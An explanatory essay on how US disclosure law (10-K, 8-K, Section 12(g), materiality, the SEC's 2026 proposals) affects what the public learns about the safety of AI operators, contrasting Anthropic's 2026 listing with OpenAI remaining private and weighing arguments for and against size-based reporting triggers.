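# How private ownership reduces public information about companies that run critical AI systems

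## Disclosure duties of listed and privately held companies

In the United States, a listed company, whose shares trade on a stock exchange, must publish regular reports on its business, finances and risks. A privately held company mostly does not have to, whether its owners are founders, venture investors or a private-equity fund, which pools investors' money to buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowing, and sell them later. Congress wrote the basic rules in 1933 and 1934 to protect people who buy shares, but anyone can read the reports, and journalists, researchers and customers do. If a company runs AI systems that lives or essential services depend on, these readers may learn from its filings about an accident, a lawsuit or an unreliable supplier. The filings usually stop after a take-private, the purchase of all of a listed company's shares. People disagree about how much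 safety information the public then loses, and how much of it is still available through safety regulators and AI laws.

Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers, show the difference. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has traded on the Nasdaq exchange since 19 November 2026. It sold its shares at $83, they opened at $111.50, and the sale raised $81.3 billion, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The $83 price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, based on figures in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is still private. In June 2026 it was valued at $852 billion and had not told the public how much money it was making or when it expected a profit, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Anyone can now download Anthropic's audited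 accounts, while OpenAI's are unavailable to the public unless they leak.

Anthropic and OpenAI both took the first step towards an initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public) in June by giving the authorities confidential drafts of their prospectuses. Anthropic announced its submission a week before OpenAI, and went through with its IPO. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that his company would not list in 2026. He called it an "ill-advised moment to go public", and *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) gives 2027 as the new target. Altman cited work on safety and alignment (keeping AI systems to their makers' intentions) as the reason, according to *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026).

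SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026 and raised $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have been listed for years, while the French developer Mistral is privately held. Companies also leave the stock market, as Hologic, an American maker of mammography machines and of AI software that helps doctors read the scans, did in April 2026.

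An AI system is critical, in the sense that matters for this subject, if its failure or misuse could injure many people or interrupt an essential service. A frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) qualifies, and so does a diagnostic tool or a driverless vehicle. An AI operator is a company that develops a critical AI system or runs it for others. What an outsider would want to know about the safety of such a company falls under five headings:

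- incidents and investigations: accidents, security breaches, recalls, lawsuits and official inquiries;
- known weaknesses: faults and limits that the company has found in its system or its safeguards;
- safety spending and staff: how much money and how many people go into testing, security and monitoring;
- control over safety decisions: who can order or stop a release, who appoints those people, and what their pay depends on;
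- finances and suppliers: whether the company can afford to keep the system running, and on whom it relies for chips, computing and power.

### Three routes into public reporting

A reporting company is one that must file regular public reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Most reporting companies are listed on an exchange, but some are not, because federal law has three separate triggers for reporting, as the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) explains. The first is an exchange listing, under Section 12(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The second is a registered offering, a sale of shares or bonds to the public, which requires the company to report under Section 15(d) even if its shares are never listed. The third, under Section 12(g), is having a very large number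 of owners, even if the company has sold nothing to the public.

Anthropic took the first two routes at once. To sell shares to the public, a company files a registration statement on Form S-1, which contains the prospectus. It may first send the SEC a confidential draft, on which SEC staff comment privately. The company must publish the S-1 at least 15 days before it begins presenting the offer to investors. OpenAI has only submitted a confidential draft, which it has not made public. "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," the company said in June in a statement quoted by ABC News.

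The third route is Section 12(g), which requires a company to start reporting if it ends a financial year with more than $10 million in assets and a class of shares with either 2,000 holders of record or 500 holders of record who are not accredited investors. (Accredited investors are institutions and well-off individuals, such as people with an income above $200,000, whom the law presumes can look after themselves.) Before 2012 the limit was 500 holders of any kind. Facebook, for example, warned investors in early 2011 that it expected to pass that limit during the year and would then have to publish its finances by April 2012. It went public in May 2012, a few weeks after Congress raised the limit.

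Apart from the $10 million threshold, the test does not depend on a company's size, and its counting method keeps the number of holders low. Suppose an AI developer worth $500 billion has paid 6,000 employees partly in shares. None of them count, because the statute excludes people who received their shares under an employee pay plan. The developer's shareholders also include 250 investment funds and corporations, each of which counts as one holder, however many people have money in it. Another 3,000 wealthy individuals have invested through 30 special-purpose vehicles, companies that exist only to hold the shares, and these count as 30 holders. The total is 280, far below the threshold of 2,000.

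An SEC rule makes a company count the investors behind an investment vehicle if it knows or has reason to know that the vehicle's main purpose is to avoid the count of holders. The number can also rise when employees sell shares to outsiders, because the buyers are counted even if the employees were not, but private companies commonly reserve the right to block such sales or buy the shares themselves. This control over the total lets a company stay private at almost any size, so some securities lawyers want to replace the count of holders with a measure of company size.

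### What the reports contain

A company must report what is material, meaning important enough that a reasonable investor would weigh it. The Supreme Court settled on that test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), it added that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and the size of its effect on the company as a whole. Because the effect is measured against the company, an accident that seriously harms people may not be material. For example, a $100 million settlement would be less than 0.01% of Anthropic's value at its IPO price.

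The main report is the annual Form 10-K, which can include information under all five headings. On incidents, the company must describe material lawsuits and any proceedings it knows a government authority is contemplating. This requirement generally does not cover investigations that have not reached that stage. Known weaknesses are most likely to appear in the risk factors section, which lists what could harm the company or its shares. A separate item covers how the company manages cybersecurity risk and which managers and directors oversee it.

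The 10-K contains little information about safety spending and staff. A company reports its total headcount and its total spending on research and development, but no rule requires it to say how much of either goes to safety. The form is most informative about finances and suppliers. It includes audited accounts, debts, long-term commitments to buy computing or energy, and management's discussion of trends it expects to matter. The company must also attach its most important contracts as exhibits, though it may redact parts of them.

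The only item in the 10-K devoted to physical safety is about mines, and there are no equivalent disclosure rules for AI. Since 2010, mine operators have had to list their safety violations and deaths. They must also report, within four business days, any order an inspector issues because of an imminent danger.

Three times a year the company also files a 10-Q, a shorter report with unaudited accounts, new lawsuits and important changes to the risk factors. The SEC gives the biggest companies 60 days after the end of the financial year to file the 10-K and 40 days after the end of the quarter to file the 10-Q, while the smallest get 90 and 45 days. A newly listed company gets the longer deadline for its first annual report, whatever its value. If Anthropic's financial year ends in December, its first 10-K is due by 31 March 2027, and until then the prospectus is the fullest account of the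 company.

A company has four business days to report on Form 8-K any event on a fixed list, such as signing or losing a major contract, a change of auditor, or the departure of a director or top executive. In July 2023 the SEC added cyber incidents to the list. *SEC cybersecurity disclosure rules 2026 update* explains that the four days start when the company decides the incident is material, not when it discovers the breach. The US Attorney General can delay publication on national-security grounds. Foreign companies with a US listing have similar duties but use different forms.

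For an AI operator, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could well fall under the cyber item of Form 8-K. The form has no specific item for a driverless car that runs someone over, a chatbot that helps a user make a weapon, or a diagnostic tool that misses tumours for a month. The company can report such incidents voluntarily under "other events", or leave them for the next 10-Q if they are material by then.

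The proxy statement, which goes to shareholders before the annual meeting, mostly covers who controls the company. It names the directors and describes how the board oversees risk. It also lists everyone who owns more than 5% of the shares, any sizeable dealings between the company and its insiders, and what the top executives earn and why. If a chief executive's bonus depended on safety targets, a reader would expect to find that there. The statement also includes shareholder proposals, under a rule that the SEC moved to scrap in September 2026 (Beyoud, 2026, *SEC moves to scrap rules on shareholder proxy proposals*).

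### Delisting and deregistration

Delisting takes a company's shares off an exchange, and deregistration ends its duty to file public reports. The two involve different forms and tests, though news stories often treat them as one event. A company can delist without deregistering.

To delist a company's shares, the company or the exchange files Form 25 with the SEC. The listing ends ten days later, along with the reporting duty that came with it. But a company that once sold shares to the public still has a duty to report under Section 15(d), which was suspended during the listing and now resumes, and one with many shareholders may come under Section 12(g). To end these duties, the company files Form 15, certifying that it has fewer than 300 holders of record, or fewer than 500 if its assets have stayed at or below $10 million for three years. A company enters the system at 2,000 holders but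 has to fall below 300 to leave it. A firm delisted for failing to meet the exchange's standards may still have thousands of shareholders, and it goes on filing 10-Ks while brokers trade its shares among themselves. After a take-private there is normally only one shareholder, so the new owner files Form 15 within days or weeks, and the reports stop at once.

A company can still have to file public reports after a buyout of all its shares if it has sold bonds in a registered offering, because Section 15(d) of the Securities Exchange Act also applies to those bonds. This legal duty lapses once the bonds have fewer than 300 holders of record, which is common because banks and brokers hold most bonds in their own names on behalf of clients. Even then, many bond contracts require the company to keep filing with the SEC until it has repaid the debt. The hospital chain HCA continued to publish 10-Ks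 between its buyout by private-equity funds in 2006 and its return to the stock market in 2011, so outsiders could follow its finances in some detail.

Borrowing by private-equity buyers does not reliably make a company's accounts public. The buyers can borrow from banks and private lenders, or sell bonds only to large institutions, and these contracts commonly let the company post its accounts on a website that only lenders can enter.

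### What privately held companies still owe

A private company in the United States may not lie to investors. The SEC's main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, covers the sale of any security, whether or not it trades on an exchange. In 2018 the SEC brought a fraud case against Theranos, a private blood-testing company that had raised more than $700 million by making false claims about its machines. But the rule only prohibits false and misleading statements and creates no general duty to disclose information. Theranos had published no accounts, and it was a newspaper and medical laboratory inspectors that exposed its problems.

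Private companies' other disclosure duties are narrow. A company that raises money privately must file Form D, a short public notice that gives the amount and the names of directors and executives. A company that issues more than $10 million of shares to its staff in a year must show those employees its accounts and a list of risks, but it may require them to keep this information confidential. Large investors negotiate for more information, also in confidence. Private-equity funds must file reports with the SEC, but these are about the funds themselves and are also confidential.

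OpenAI has two further duties because of its unusual structure. Like Anthropic, it is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Delaware law requires such companies to report to their shareholders on that purpose at least every two years, but not to publish the report. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI has public tax returns, but they don't cover the business. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told the Associated Press in April that the company was already "acting with the good hygiene of a public company", for instance in how it measures revenue. That may well improve its eventual filings, but it gives the public no information in the meantime.

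Britain and the European Union make publishing accounts a condition of limited liability, the rule that owners can lose no more than they put in. The condition applies whether or not a company's shares trade. A private company in Britain has nine months from the end of its financial year to file its accounts at Companies House, where anyone can read them free of charge. Unless it is small, it must add a report that describes its principal risks. The largest private companies must also explain how their boards govern them, and a register shows who owns more than a quarter of a company. The EU's Accounting Directive of 2013 requires limited companies to publish accounts within twelve months and makes all but the smaller ones describe their main risks. Member states may let small companies leave out the profit and loss account.

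These accounts occasionally reveal more than an American listing does. Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. The 10-K of Google's parent gave no separate results for DeepMind, but DeepMind's British accounts showed a loss of about £477 million for 2019. Such accounts are a limited source of information about safety. They are filed once a year, many months after the year ends, so an accident in January could go unmentioned on the register until the autumn of the following year. The description of risks can be a page of generalities, and the accounts of an American company's British subsidiary cover only the subsidiary.

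| | Listed US company | Unlisted US reporting company | Private US company | Private UK or EU company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Anthropic | HCA, 2006–2011 | OpenAI | Mistral |
| Annual accounts | 10-K, audited, within 60 to 90 days | Same | None for the public | On a public register within 9 months (UK) or 12 months (EU); small companies may omit parts |
| Reports during the year | Three 10-Qs | Same | None | None |
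| Sudden events | 8-K within four business days | Same | None | None |
| Risks | Risk factors in the 10-K, except from small filers | Same | For investors and some employees, in confidence | Principal risks, except from small companies |
| Board, pay and owners | Proxy statement | In the 10-K; a proxy statement only if Section 12(g) applies | Names of directors and executives on Form D | Directors; in the UK also owners of more than 25% |

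### The SEC's 2026 proposals

In 2026 the SEC proposed to cut what listed companies must report, in several separate rules. None of them was final in early December.

On 5 May the SEC proposed letting companies report every half-year instead of every quarter (Newsfile, *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies*, 2026). A company that chose this would file one new Form 10-S and one 10-K a year in place of three 10-Qs and a 10-K, and would make the choice annually by ticking a box on the cover of its 10-K (Orrick, *SEC proposes elective semiannual reporting option for public companies*, 2026). The 8-K rules would not change, so the delay would affect events that do not require an 8-K, including most AI accidents. A material lawsuit over an accident in July, which now has to appear in a report due in November, could go unreported until the 10-K the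 following winter. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) argues that the SEC has overstated the benefits of the change and understated the harms.

The rule that the SEC proposed on 19 May would change far more. At present, the heaviest duties fall on companies that have reported for at least a year and have a public float (the market value of the shares that outsiders hold) of $700 million or more. The proposal would raise these thresholds to 60 months of reporting and a float of $2 billion in two consecutive years. The SEC's *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026) estimates that the share of reporting companies with the heaviest duties would fall from 35.4% to 19.2%. All the others could use the lighter rules that now exist for small or newly listed companies. They could describe their business more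 briefly, provide two years of audited results instead of three, and would not need an outside auditor to assess their financial controls. They could also leave risk factors out of the 10-K and the 10-Q.

The waiting time would apply to every newcomer, whatever its value. The SEC does not discuss particular AI companies, but Anthropic and SpaceX both became reporting companies in 2026. If their financial years end in December, neither would have to make the full set of disclosures until its 10-K for 2031, filed in 2032. For five years, two of the main frontier developers could lawfully publish annual reports without risk factors, the section most likely to describe known weaknesses. They would still have to provide audited accounts, 8-Ks and management's discussion of results. Many companies would probably include risk factors voluntarily, since a written warning helps in court if the share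 price later falls.

The rule would move about 1,386 companies from full to reduced disclosure, by the count of Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami who wrote to the SEC to oppose the rule in its present form. Georgiev lists several that have been reporting for less than 60 months. They include GE HealthCare, whose scanners make heavy use of AI and which has a float of $34 billion, and GE Vernova, which makes power-station and grid equipment and has a float of $144 billion. Both were mature businesses inside General Electric before it spun them off, and both now file everything that the largest companies must.

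Another proposal concerns executive pay. Ho (2026), in *SEC nears proposal to scale back executive compensation disclosures*, reported that the White House received a draft for review on 26 August. According to Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures*, the version the SEC then issued would cut the number of senior officers whose earnings a company must detail and the perks it must list. Davis Polk's *SEC proposes to significantly reduce executive compensation disclosure for many public companies* notes that a newly listed company with revenue above $1.25 billion currently gets no relief on pay disclosure. Companies the size of Anthropic and SpaceX must therefore explain in detail what their executives' bonuses reward. If the SEC adopted both proposals, such companies would be among those with the least to explain when newly listed.

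The cybersecurity disclosure rules may be cut next, though so far only industry has asked for this. In April, five financial trade associations urged the SEC to rescind, or at least narrow, both the 8-K item on cyber incidents and the cybersecurity section of the 10-K (SIFMA, *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K*, 2026). According to freewritings.law (2026), one of their arguments is that no other single risk has its own disclosure rule, which is roughly true apart from mining. Rescission would therefore remove the only 8-K item that comes close to covering a safety incident at an AI operator.

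The SEC argues that the May proposals would increase public information overall. The number of companies filing on its domestic forms fell from 6,996 in 2004 to 5,976 in 2024, and the agency attributes part of the decline to the cost of reporting. If lighter duties lead more companies to list and stay listed, the public gets shorter reports from more companies. The SEC adds that companies still under the full rules would account for 93.5% of total public float. Georgiev replies that a share of total market value is the wrong measure because disclosure law works company by company. Georgiev also calls the evidence that cheaper reporting brings more listings "mixed at best".

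His first point matters especially for safety, because a full report from one AI developer gives no information about the faults in another's system. On his second point, OpenAI is the company whose listing would add the most public information, but it may not be waiting for cheaper reporting. In June it said that it wanted to do things that are "likely easier as a private company", which could include avoiding disclosure. By September, Altman's stated reason for waiting was safety work, which no change to Form 10-K would speed up.

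## The case that going private removes safety information the public needs

OpenAI can keep its accounts private until it lists its shares, and it can postpone the listing as often as it likes. Some securities lawyers, regulators and politicians think US law should not leave that choice to a company of its size. Allison Herren Lee, an SEC commissioner from 2019 to 2022, made this argument in her October 2021 speech *Going Dark*. She said that very large private companies had changed how millions of people travel and had launched civilians into space, yet "there is little public information available about their activities". Reed (2022), a Democratic senator, quoted the passage when he introduced a bill to make such companies report.

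Lee and Reed were mainly worried about companies that never list, but their argument applies at least as well to public companies that go private and stop filing reports. The argument depends on four features of SEC filings: companies are legally liable for them, they follow a fixed form and timetable, anyone can read them for free, and no other US rule requires large private companies to give a general account of themselves.

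### Why other sources do not replace a filing

Investors can sue over a misleading filing, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to include bad news. In Asia Times in June 2026, Marta Khomyn, who teaches finance at Adelaide University, described a hypothetical case in which Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of its Claude Mythos model and North Korean hackers used it to break into US government systems. If Anthropic were listed, its share price would probably fall, and investors could sue it for not disclosing the risk of a leak. To avoid such a suit, Anthropic would want to describe the risk in advance. Khomyn concedes that this works only for harms that eventually affect the share price, and that it protects investors first and everyone else indirectly.

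The law is somewhat narrower than her example suggests. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that Rule 10b-5 does not cover pure silence, so investors would have to point to a statement that the omission made misleading. The rule for prospectuses is stricter. Buyers can sue over a material fact that the S-1 should have contained, without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

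A listed company still runs a much greater legal risk than a private one, because it publishes long documents that can turn out to be half true. In 2018 Google found a bug in its Google+ social network that had exposed users' data. Its parent, Alphabet, then told investors in a 10-Q that its risk factors had not materially changed. Alphabet paid $350 million in 2024 to settle the resulting lawsuit. But the public had learned of the bug from the *Wall Street Journal*, so in this case the threat of liability did not get Alphabet to disclose it first.

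The threat of shareholder lawsuits is also getting weaker. Renta (2026), in *SpaceX Took Official Step To Go Public*, notes that since September 2025 the SEC has let companies go public with clauses that force shareholders into confidential arbitration. Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, prohibits such clauses. Texas, SpaceX's legal home, lets companies require anyone who brings a shareholder lawsuit to hold a 3% stake. SpaceX sold about 4% of its shares for $75 billion, so a 3% stake would cost more than $50 billion. Renta still thinks it is better for large companies to be listed than private.

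Every 10-K has the same items in the same order and is due by a known date, which makes some gaps visible. A reader can compare this year's lawsuits with last year's, or Anthropic's suppliers with Alphabet's, and ask why an entry has disappeared. This is much harder with a company's blog posts, because the company chooses the topic, the measure and the date. Caroline Crenshaw, then an SEC commissioner, warned in December 2025 that investors would come to rely on stale data, social media posts, or voluntary figures that are "cherry picked at worst", according to Markets Media's *SEC Commissioner Crenshaw Warns on Markets Turning Into Casinos*. However, a gap is visible only in information that the form requires. The 10-K has no item on AI accidents, so a reader can infer little from a filing that mentions none.

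Anyone can read the reports for free on EDGAR, the SEC's online database, as soon as hedge funds can. Reed complained that savers own parts of large private companies through pension funds but cannot see basic information about them, and that employees paid in shares cannot tell what the shares are worth. For safety, the most important readers may have no money in the company. For instance, a hospital choosing software to read scans has good reason to check whether the supplier can afford to maintain it.

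The last part of the argument is that no other federal rule requires a large private company to describe its business as a whole. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, asks the maker of a diagnostic tool about the tool, and would not normally ask whether the maker's debts leave enough money to support it. Lee noted that large private companies do not even have to get their financial statements audited. Industry rules for these companies "may be quite sparse", Lee said in The Block's *Rise in privately funded crypto unicorns worries SEC commissioner* (2021). Jia, in *The LLM Public Offering* (March 2026), applied the point to frontier developers, which have no single regulator comparable to the FDA. Jia expected the first S-1 from Anthropic or OpenAI to be the first legally enforceable account of how such a company operates.

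### Publicness

Securities law was written for investors, so critics can reasonably ask why it should serve hospitals and journalists. The best-known answer comes from Langevoort and Thompson (2013), who define publicness in *"Publicness" in Contemporary Securities Regulation After the JOBS Act* as "what society demands of powerful institutions, in terms of transparency, accountability, and openness", if people are to accept their power as legitimate. They argue that this demand has shaped securities law since the 1970s, although Congress and the SEC usually talk about investors.

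Proponents of this view cite a series of scandals at large companies and the laws that followed. After hundreds of companies were accused of bribery, Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which banned bribing foreign officials even when it was profitable for shareholders. The frauds at Enron and WorldCom, which cost employees their pensions and competitors billions of dollars, led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added duties to report on mine safety and on minerals from African war zones. These two duties are hard to explain as help for people choosing shares.

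Langevoort and Thompson conclude that reporting companies should be divided into two classes. Smaller ones would have to make only the core disclosures that investors need, while companies with a large "societal footprint" would have to make the full set. They suggest a market value of $700 million as the dividing line. The SEC's May 2026 proposal would do roughly the opposite for companies new to reporting. For five years, Anthropic would have to disclose less than a $3 billion manufacturer that has been reporting for a decade.

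In *The Deregulation of Private Capital and the Decline of the Public Company* (2017), Duke law professor Elisabeth de Fontenay describes how private companies benefit from public companies' disclosures. Companies originally agreed to disclose their affairs so that they could raise money from the general public. Congress and the SEC then made it so easy to raise large sums privately that companies had much less reason to do so. Private companies and their investors can still use listed companies' prices and filings for free. OpenAI, for example, can study Anthropic's accounts without publishing its own. De Fontenay doubts that this can last, because each company that stays private leaves less information for everyone else.

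Both of these arguments still rely on investor disclosure to inform other people. In *Not Everything Is About Investors* (2020), Ann Lipton, another law professor, instead calls for mandatory disclosure designed for employees, customers, local communities and regulators. She argues that these groups have long used securities filings and lose out when companies stay private, even though they still need the information. Of the three arguments, Lipton's is furthest from existing law, but it suits AI safety best because disclosure rules written for the public could require companies to report injuries and near misses whether or not they were material to shareholders.

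Lee relied on this scholarship in her 2021 speech, which Cooley PubCo's *SEC Commissioners speak* (2021) summarises. She compared the growth of private markets to two earlier periods when large parts of the economy were opaque. Congress responded to the first in the 1930s by requiring listed companies to report. In 1964 it responded to the second, a boom in off-exchange share trading, by adding Section 12(g). By 2021 there were about 900 private companies worth more than $1 billion, up from 39 in 2013, and Lee said that reporting had become increasingly optional. *SEC Dem Fears 'High-Speed Collision' In Private Markets* (Corso, 2025) reports that in September 2025 Crenshaw, then the SEC's only Democrat, warned of a "high-speed collision" if the agency let more ordinary people into private markets without protecting them properly.

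### A trigger based on size or reach

In *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars* (May 2026), Dorna Moini, a lawyer who founded a legal-software company, applied these ideas to frontier developers. She accepts that Cargill, Koch and Mars are huge and private and that "the country is fine", but thinks frontier developers are different because other businesses have built AI models into their daily work. When OpenAI's services failed for about 12 hours on 10 June 2025, customer-service tools at many other companies stopped working too. She compares the models to Amazon's cloud computing, except that Amazon is publicly traded.

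Moini would leave the 10-K and 10-Q as they are but change which companies must file them. She would add triggers such as revenue, valuation or number of employees to Section 12(g)'s count of holders. A company that met any of these would have to report but would not have to list or sell shares. Her example is a company with 200 institutional holders, a $500 billion valuation and a million business customers, which today does not have to file public reports.

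Two proposals show how a new rule might treat that company. Lee wanted the SEC to count the investors behind each holder of record, possibly including those in special-purpose vehicles and partnerships. Reed's 2022 U.S. Senate bill, the *Private Markets Transparency and Accountability Act*, would have added two size tests to Section 12(g). In the table, insiders own 60% of the company's shares, and the company has $25 billion in revenue, 4,000 employees and 1,500 contractors.

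| Test | Threshold | The company's figure | Must it report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present rule | 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who are not accredited | 200, all accredited | No |
| Lee's count | 2,000 investors, counting those behind each holder | 200 if every holder is a corporation; 10,000 if every holder is a fund with 50 investors | Depends on the holders |
| Reed's valuation test | More than $700 million, leaving out affiliates' shares | $200 billion | Yes |
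| Reed's revenue test | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least 5,000 workers, including contractors | $25 billion and 5,500 workers | Yes |

Under Reed's valuation test, the company could avoid registering only if outsiders held less than 0.14% of its shares. It would have to register within 18 months of the end of the financial year in which it passed the threshold, so a company that passed it in 2026 would have until the end of June 2028. The revenue test is easier to avoid because it also requires a minimum number of workers, and AI developers can earn a great deal with few staff. Without its contractors, the company in the table would have fallen 1,000 workers short.

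Reed's bill would have done less about take-privates. Its valuation test excludes shares held by affiliates, the people or firms that control a company, so it would not count the shares of a private-equity fund that has bought a whole company. Hologic, with sales of about $4 billion a year, would also have fallen below the revenue threshold. But the revenue test would cover Cargill, Koch and Mars, which Moini is content to leave private. To separate them from OpenAI, a rule would have to measure how much other businesses depend on a company, and she does not propose a figure for that.

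Moini's change would probably need a new statute, though she says it would not. Congress wrote the thresholds into the Exchange Act, and the SEC cannot add a revenue test to them. The SEC can define "held of record", and Lee thought this power let it count the investors behind each holder. Platt (2022), in *Legal Guardrails for a Unicorn Crackdown*, disagrees, concluding that the SEC may look behind a holder only in limited circumstances, mainly to stop evasion. The Act uses "beneficial owner" in some sections and "of record" in Section 12(g), and courts usually treat such differences as deliberate. Democrats also tried at least four times to put beneficial owners into the 2012 law that raised the threshold, and failed each time.

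The SEC began work on a plan for more transparency from private companies, as Kiernan (2022) reported in *SEC Pushes for More Transparency From Private Companies*, but it did not publish a proposal. Reed's bill got one hearing, in December 2022, and died, according to LegiScan's *Private Markets Transparency and Accountability Act* (2022). The current SEC is moving in the opposite direction. On 30 September 2026 it issued proposals meant to give more Americans access to private investments, according to Law360's *SEC Proposes Expanding Private Market Access*. A new bill has somewhat better prospects now that Democrats have won both houses of Congress, as *Senate Banking Democrats Urge SEC Chair Atkins to Withdraw Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026) notes, though the president could veto it.

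### Cost, trade secrets and acquisitions

Filing public disclosures would cost a large frontier developer a small share of its revenue. SEC chairman Paul Atkins, who argues that reporting already costs too much, told Congress in February 2026 that public companies spend about $2.7 billion a year on their annual disclosures, according to Cryptopolitan's *SEC Chair Atkins targets $2.7B annual regulatory burden* (2026). That is about $450,000 for each of the roughly 6,000 companies that file on the SEC's domestic forms. A frontier developer would pay much more than the average, and would also spend managers' time and face lawsuits. But even if its filings cost a hundred times the average, that would be $45 million, or less than 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $25 billion a year.

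The cost objection is much stronger for small companies. In 1999 a new rule required every company quoted on the OTC Bulletin Board, an American trading system, to file reports with the SEC. A study cited by Langevoort and Thompson found that 76% of the companies that had not been filing left the system rather than start. Langevoort and Thompson add that such evidence is of little use for judging companies like Facebook before its IPO. The cost objection is therefore an argument against a low threshold, and Reed's $700 million may be too low because it would cover hundreds of start-ups that nobody would call infrastructure.

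The risk to trade secrets is harder to quantify. If a company has to reveal its research or plans too early, competitors can copy them, and it may invest less as a result. Defenders of disclosure can answer that the 10-K does not require model designs or training methods, that companies may redact parts of their contracts, and that Alphabet and Microsoft compete in AI while filing all the required reports. This answer works for accounts and ownership but is weaker for safety, because companies especially want to keep the weaknesses of their models and safeguards secret, sometimes for the good reason that attackers could exploit them. If companies may already leave such information out of their filings, the public loses less safety information when the filings stop.

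The remaining dispute is over why companies stay private. A letter to Atkins dated 30 October 2026 urged him to withdraw the SEC's proposals to cut disclosure, and blamed weak rules in private markets for the shortage of listings. It cited the growth in offerings under Regulation D, the most common way to raise money without registering with the SEC, from nearly 14,000 in 2009, which raised $588 billion, to more than 34,000 in 2025, which raised nearly $2.4 trillion. On this account, reducing the duties of listed companies will not lead many more companies to list, because they could still raise plenty of money privately while answering fewer questions.

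Deregulation is only part of the explanation, because a start-up can also sell itself to a larger company. Eckbo and Lithell (2025), in *Merger-Driven Listing Dynamics*, calculate that the entire shortfall in US listings since the 1990s would disappear if acquired private companies were counted as new listings. Stricter rules for private companies might push more of them to sell. The public could then know even less, because a fault or contract that would be material to a start-up may be far too small to appear in the buyer's accounts.

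This weakens the letter's prediction about listings more than it weakens the case for disclosure. A disclosure rule triggered by size would apply to a large private company whatever its reasons for not listing. Few buyers could afford a frontier developer, and private companies worth more than $1 billion choose an IPO more often than a sale. But some AI developers are sold. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, four months before its own IPO, and its reporting duties on xAI now depend on what is material to a company that also launches rockets and runs a satellite network.

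These arguments don't show that the public loses safety information. Lee and Reed wrote mostly about investors, fraud and the health of markets, and Moini says securities law is the wrong tool for regulating AI safety. To get from their arguments to a loss of safety, one has to show that filings contain safety information, such as news of an accident, a failing safeguard or an unreliable supplier, that readers could not have learned from a regulator, a court, a newspaper or the company's website. Less might be enough if, as research on mines suggests, managers act differently when facts that are already public also appear in a filing.

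## The case against relying on stock-market disclosure for safety

Most critics of using securities law for safety want the public to know more about AI operators, but they think SEC filings are a poor way to achieve this. Some point out that companies write filings for investors, who may lose nothing when other people get hurt. Others would require anyone who runs a dangerous system to report on it, whether or not the company has sold shares. A separate argument is that a stock-market listing makes companies less careful, so it could reduce safety even if it gave the public more information.

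### Harm that costs the company little

In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026), published three weeks before Anthropic listed, Bhaskar Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, criticized the company's prospectus. Almost a third of the prospectus is about risks, including catastrophic ones, but it describes them as possible costs to Anthropic. Chakravorti compares it with a register of AI harms that he compiled with the charity Oxfam. Its 103 entries record who suffered each harm. His examples are a person in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud, a Polish doctor whose skills declined from relying on AI, and a Kenyan worker who had to label traumatic material.

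These examples are weaker than Chakravorti's general point. The Dutch tax authority ran the fraud algorithm, and the Kenyan worker's employer was a contractor for OpenAI, so nobody would look for either case in an Anthropic filing. The Polish case is more relevant, because people can also lose skills by relying on Anthropic's models. He found one passing mention of overreliance in the prospectus and none of lost skills.

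The legal reason for such gaps is the materiality test, which measures an event by its effect on the company. In a hypothetical accident at a listed developer of Anthropic's size, a model update makes a hospital triage tool underrate the signs of sepsis, and 40 people die before the staff notice. The families sue the developer for $10 million each, or $400 million in total.

The SEC's rule on legal proceedings lets a company leave out a claim for damages worth no more than 10% of its current assets, which are mainly cash and assets it expects to turn into cash within a year. Anthropic raised $93.5 billion in its IPO after the banks used their option to buy extra shares, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). If the developer in the example held that much in cash, it would not have to mention claims below about $9.35 billion. The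 rule counts similar lawsuits together, but the 40 families' combined claims would still be far too small to require disclosure.

The general test of materiality leads to much the same result. Anthropic's shares were worth $1.2 trillion on their second day of trading, so even certain defeat in court would cost about 0.03% of the company's value, or three cents on an $87 share. SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, counted damage of more than $500 million as a "critical harm", as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. A loss of $500 million would also be small for Anthropic, at about 0.04% of $1.2 trillion.

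The triage accident could still become material if hospitals dropped the model or a regulator banned it, because the developer might then lose billions in sales. But hospitals can only react to an accident they know about. Until then, the company must estimate how likely the news is to get out, and if it expects the accident to stay secret, it may decide it has nothing to report. A developer worth $3 billion would have a much harder time justifying leaving out the same accident, since $400 million is 13% of its value. The materiality test is therefore least demanding for the biggest companies, whose systems usually reach the most people.

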